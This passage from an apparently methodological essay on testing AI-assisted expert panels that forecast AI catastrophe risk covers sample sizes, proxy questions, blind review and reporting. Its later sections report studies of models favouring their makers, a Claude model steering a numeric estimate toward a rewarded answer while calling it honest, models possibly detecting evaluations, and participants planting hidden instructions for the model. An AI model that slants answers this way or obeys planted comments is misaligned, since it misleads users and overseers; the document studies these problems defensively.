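At the 5% significance level, the first $z$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real, the second is 0.84. The groups of different AI models that Schneider and Schramm studied give two realistic examples. When the models shared the same information, exchanging forecasts brought a gain of 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.117:

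$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.117}{0.020}\right)^2 \approx 268$$

When each model had different information, the gain was 0.022 but the standard deviation was 0.237:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.237}{0.022}\right)^2 \approx 910$$

The gains are almost the same, but detecting the second takes more than three times as many questions because the forecasts changed much more erratically in that case. With their 202 questions, Schneider and Schramm had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.023 in the first case and 0.047 in the second.

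*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this reverse calculation when the number of questions is fixed, so that a researcher can decide whether the test is worth running. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, requires about 350 predictions to detect an edge of 0.02 over the market. That figure is for a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and so needs fewer predictions than a two-sided test.

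For a trial with people, 268 is close to a minimum. Each of these changes to the first example raises it:

| Change | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| None | 268 |
| The organiser makes three comparisons and corrects for this | 358 |
| Each group answers ten questions, and its results on them have a correlation of 0.05 | 389 |
| The organiser compares the improvement in one set of groups with that in another | 537 |
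| The true gain is only 0.010 | 1,073 |

The fourth row matters most. Schneider and Schramm compared each group with itself before and after the exchange. A trial of an AI mediator compares groups of different people, and the improvement varies in both sets of groups. If those variations are unrelated and equally large, the trial needs twice as many questions. With each group of five answering ten questions, 537 questions would take 54 groups in each of the three conditions with people, or 810 participants in total.

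Most organisers can't recruit 810 people, let alone 810 experts, so they should decide how large an improvement would justify the effort of using the tool. An improvement of 0.05, from 0.50 to 0.45, would raise the typical probability given to what actually happened from about 61% to 64%. Detecting it would take about 125 questions and 195 people, after allowing for the correlation within groups. A reader could run that trial with a university's help. If it detected no improvement, the tool might still have a small benefit, but a large one would be unlikely.

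### Questions that resolve soon

The trial needs proxy questions, which resemble the question about catastrophe but resolve soon. These can be about capabilities, such as the score an AI system will reach on a hacking test by June, or about incidents, such as whether a named regulator will confirm that an AI-assisted attack closed a hospital.

Questions about incidents track harm more directly than questions about test scores, but they are harder to resolve. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists raised several problems with incident data. Public trackers of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, and sources differ widely on the damage. An incident question can therefore resolve as "no" because nobody recorded what happened. Test scores give clearer answers, but they show what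 an AI can do under test conditions, not how often people will use it to cause harm.

The larger problem is that skill on near questions may not carry over to rare catastrophes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that neither the worried nor the unworried participants were more accurate on short-range questions. This finding doesn't show whether a process that improves near forecasts also improves distant ones, which a trial of the process would have to establish.

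There is reason to expect some gains on near-term questions to carry over to questions about catastrophe. A mediator that detects when panellists read a question differently, for example, should help on any question. Other gains may not carry over, because people do well on most near-term questions by expecting the present trend to continue, and a catastrophe would break that trend. An AI tool that nudged everyone towards expecting little change would probably score well in the trial and be dangerously wrong about a catastrophe.

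Asking about rare events directly solves this only if the trial includes a large number of them. Suppose it includes 300 independent events that each have a 1% chance. On average three will happen, but about one time in 20 none will, and then a panel that said 0.1% for every event will score better than one that correctly said 1%.

An organiser can at best vary how distant and how unusual the proxy questions are, and check whether the gain persists. If discussion with AI reduces log loss by 0.05 on three-month questions but by only 0.01 on two-year questions, there is little reason to expect any gain on a question about 2100. A similar gain on both would be encouraging, but extrapolating from two years to 75 would still require judgement.

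### Predicting other people's answers

Forecasters can also predict what other forecasters will say, which an organiser can check at once. In the tournament, people who did this well gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the best and worst fifths:

| | Best at predicting others | Worst at predicting others |
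|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The paper suggests that the first group plausibly understood its opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust its lower estimates. But people often assume that others think roughly as they do. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 1%, so a superforecaster at 7% who made this assumption would predict the others' estimates badly, even if 7% was right, while one at 0.4% would be only slightly off.

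*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of computers with subjective experience, found much less of a pattern. Of about 50 correlations between skill at predicting other participants' answers and answers to the remaining questions, four were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. According to the survey's report, a good score may come from guessing who else was in the sample. An organiser can use prediction scores to check whether deliberation helped people understand each other, but should not treat them as a substitute for a measure of accuracy.

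### Consistency between related estimates

Some errors show up without any outcome. Suppose a panellist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 at 5%, and thinks it equally likely that governments will or won't license large training runs. The same person puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% with licensing and 12% without it. These answers imply

$$0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 12\% = 7\%$$

At least one of the estimates must be wrong. An organiser can spread such questions through a survey and compare the size of the gaps in each condition.

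The check has to use each person's answers, because the panel's medians can be inconsistent even when every panellist is consistent. Suppose catastrophes come only from misuse or accidents, never both. One panellist gives 1% for misuse, 9% for accidents and 10% in total. Another gives 9%, 1% and 10%, and a third gives 1%, 1% and 2%. The medians are then 1% for misuse, 1% for accidents and 10% in total, which don't add up.

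Consistency is also a weak reason to trust an estimate, although large gaps are a good reason to distrust one. An AI assistant could adjust a panellist's numbers until they add up without bringing any of them closer to the truth, and someone who answers 0% to every question is perfectly consistent.

Jackson and colleagues describe a related check for risk models. The modeller changes each input and sees whether the same few inputs still matter most. If the model's total depends heavily on one poorly known input, readers should hear about that input first.

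### Adding and withholding evidence

Panels should respond to evidence according to how much it matters. To test this, the organiser could give a random half of the groups an extra document, such as a report of a test in which an AI system copied itself to another computer. Before anyone sees it, all the panellists write down what their risk estimate would be if an AI system did this in a test. Someone who expects to move from 5% to 10% but moves to 25% after reading a vivid account has probably responded to more than the result.

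Other groups could get a newspaper article about a test they have already read about. The article contains no new evidence, so their estimates should not change. If the estimates rise more in the AI condition, the mediator may be counting the same test twice.

An organiser can check panellists' rationales by withholding evidence. If most panellists cite one study as their main reason, the organiser can leave it out for some groups and see whether their estimates differ from those of the other groups. If the estimates don't differ, the panellists may have reached them in another way and cited the study afterwards.

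These tests can show that a panel responds in the wrong direction or to the wrong things, but usually not that it changes its estimate by the right amount, since nobody knows how much a self-copying AI should raise the chance of a catastrophe.

### Blind review of rationales

Reviewers can score the rationales for factual errors, missing scenarios and relevant past cases, but they shouldn't know which condition each one came from. AI-assisted prose is often easy to recognise, so hiding the label may not be enough. The organiser could first have a person rewrite every rationale as a plain list of claims.

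If the reviewer is a language model, labels showing who wrote each answer can bias its choice. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to choose the best of four answers to the same question. One model had written all four, but the researchers randomly labelled each with a different model's name. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer labelled as an older Claude model's 37% of the time and the one labelled as GPT-4o's 26% of the time. Without bias, it would have chosen each 25% of the time.

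On a second set of questions, telling the agents to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias from Claude Code but not from OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it from both. Deleting the labels before the reviewer sees the file is simpler and safer.

Even a fair reviewer can mistake better-looking rationales for better judgement. Schneider and Schramm gave their models more background information and found that the rationales seemed better and cited facts that looked relevant, but the forecasts were not detectably more accurate. A reviewer who had only the rationales would probably have reported an improvement.

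### What specialists doubt about expert estimates

The workshop participants thought expert judgement was necessary but had serious doubts about it. Few people know both a field such as biological weapons and how AI systems work in practice, and even they struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from. The participants thought superforecasters might fill some of the gap. They left open whether a generalist can judge how much an AI system helps with one technical step of a cyberattack.

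Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers turn to experts partly because tests of AI systems are inadequate. A test might show that a model can find a software flaw, but not whether criminals would use it or whether the victim would notice, so experts judge the rest. If organisers rely on them too heavily, they fill gaps in the evidence with opinions that may then be mistaken for measurements.

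Using simulated experts is also circular, because the panel consists of the same kind of system whose risks it is estimating. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models may detect when they are being evaluated and slant their answers. Policymakers may also distrust a language model's estimate even if it is as good as a person's.

Krystal Jackson and Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the report, led work on the two risk-modelling methods it compares. They have an interest in the field's success, which makes their account of its weaknesses more convincing.

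The workshop's most useful suggestion was to test risk models in parts. Researchers already run uplift studies, in which beginners attempt a task such as a hacking challenge with an AI system's help. An organiser could ask the panels in all four conditions of the trial to predict the result of such a study before it is published. If the panels expect AI to raise beginners' success rate from 20% to 35%, and the study finds that it rises to only 24%, they have overestimated one of the steps that lead to a catastrophe.

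Uplift results are a better proxy than most benchmark scores because they concern what people can do with AI, and researchers can get them without waiting for a disaster. They still leave out the attackers' motives and the defenders' response. Uplift studies are also expensive, so a trial might include only a handful of questions based on them. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* likewise suggests testing simulated experts on questions with known answers, and the same uplift results would provide such answers.

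### When the model's maker has a stake

A panel on AI risk may use a model whose developer would lose money if the panel's estimates led to strict regulation. Researchers have begun to test whether models favour the companies that made them.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. The prompts asked, for example, whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers calculated how much kinder each company's models were to their own maker, after allowing for differences between models, stories, prompts and judges:

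| Company | Extra favour towards its own stories | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

(A value of 1 would mean complete favour towards the maker and complete disfavour towards everyone else.)

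On the judges' five-point scale, the xAI effect is about 0.6 of a point and the OpenAI effect is about 0.14. The smaller effect would go unnoticed in a single conversation. The judge models weren't told which model had written each answer, and they showed no such favouritism, which is another argument for blind review. At the four companies with a clear effect, each company's newest model was its least biased. That could reflect real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

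The experiment doesn't show why the bias exists. Finke and Casper consider that companies may have deliberately trained the bias into their models, that it may be a side effect of other training, or that models may have developed it on their own. An organiser has the same problem in all three cases.

Betley and colleagues came closer to testing a forecast. They asked models for the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google. The researchers warn against using the results to rank companies because they developed their tests mainly on Claude models.

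The problem remains even if the assistant supplies only evidence and no forecast. In another of their tests, a user with an interesting job asked for research on whether to leave it for a duller, better-paid one. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape dull jobs. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the new job was at Anthropic, and in 15% when the current job was. A panellist would see only one answer, which might look reasonable on its own.

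Models may also have views about AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. In *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026), four models that stood in for teachers all overstated the benefits teachers see in AI. But most also overstated the risks teachers see, and GPT-5.2's risk score was higher than that of teachers in any country surveyed.

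None of these experiments included a question about the probability of a catastrophe, and together they don't show which direction a model's bias would take on that question. A model might understate a danger that reflects badly on its developer, or overstate one because its training data contains so many warnings. Organisers should use models from at least two developers, which makes bias in favour of a single company easier to spot, though any bias that all the models share would remain.

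They can also ask the same question several times, changing only the company named in a passing remark. The name should not affect an estimate for the whole industry. If the question is about one company's product, though, the answer may reasonably differ because companies take different precautions.

People and organisations have conflicts of interest as well. Workshop participants thought an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to produce the first risk model and independent evaluators to challenge it. On a deliberative panel, a developer could reasonably explain how its system works, but it should not choose the questions, the mediator or the published results.

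### Participants who try to steer the tool

A participant may have a reason to influence the model as well as the other panellists. They could submit the same argument under several names, hide instructions to the model in a comment, or describe the consequences of an estimate so that one answer looks more virtuous.

Betley and colleagues' experiments show that the last of these can work, although they did not involve attacks by participants. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an answer on the other side to a bad one. The threshold was the model's median answer when no money was mentioned, so about half of its answers should have fallen on each side. About 90% fell on the good side for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro,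 compared with 58% for GPT-5.6.

In one case, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer below 40 million. The summary of its reasoning began at 54 million spots and moved through 48 and 41 million to 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest. An organiser therefore can't rely on a model's assurance that it ignored something.

The bet was artificial, but something similar may arise naturally on a risk panel. If someone comments that a high estimate will lead to rules that save lives, a model may give a higher estimate as a result. The organiser should ask for the probability in a separate step, with the policy arguments removed, then restore the arguments and check whether the answer changes.

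To check whether one participant has skewed a summary, the organiser can remove each participant's comments in turn and run the model again. If the summary changes a lot, a person should find out why, but the change doesn't prove manipulation, since one expert may have supplied the only description of a real danger. Software should treat comments as material to summarise, never as instructions, and a person should look for duplicates. These precautions will miss some attempts at manipulation. The private first estimates are useful here too, because participants make them before there is a summary that could influence them.

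### What to report

Readers can judge a process only if they can see what went into it. Some scenarios may be too dangerous to publish in detail. The workshop participants favoured releasing the general findings widely and keeping sensitive details for trusted technical bodies. Almost everything else can go in an appendix:

- All the first-round estimates, without names. A reader can then work out what a simple median would have given and how far the discussion moved it.
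- The spread between different models' estimates, separately from the spread between copies of one model and the spread between people.
- Dissenting rationales in their authors' own words, including those that only one person supported.
- The full prompts, with any versions that the organisers tried and dropped. Schneider and Schramm printed the prompts for both of their rounds, so another team can repeat the exchange.
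- The exact model versions, the dates of use, the settings, and whether the models could search the web. "Claude" or "GPT" is not enough, since Finke and Casper found differences between models from the same company.
- Every change that people made, such as corrections to an AI summary, rejected comments, reworded questions and excluded groups, with the original beside the final version.
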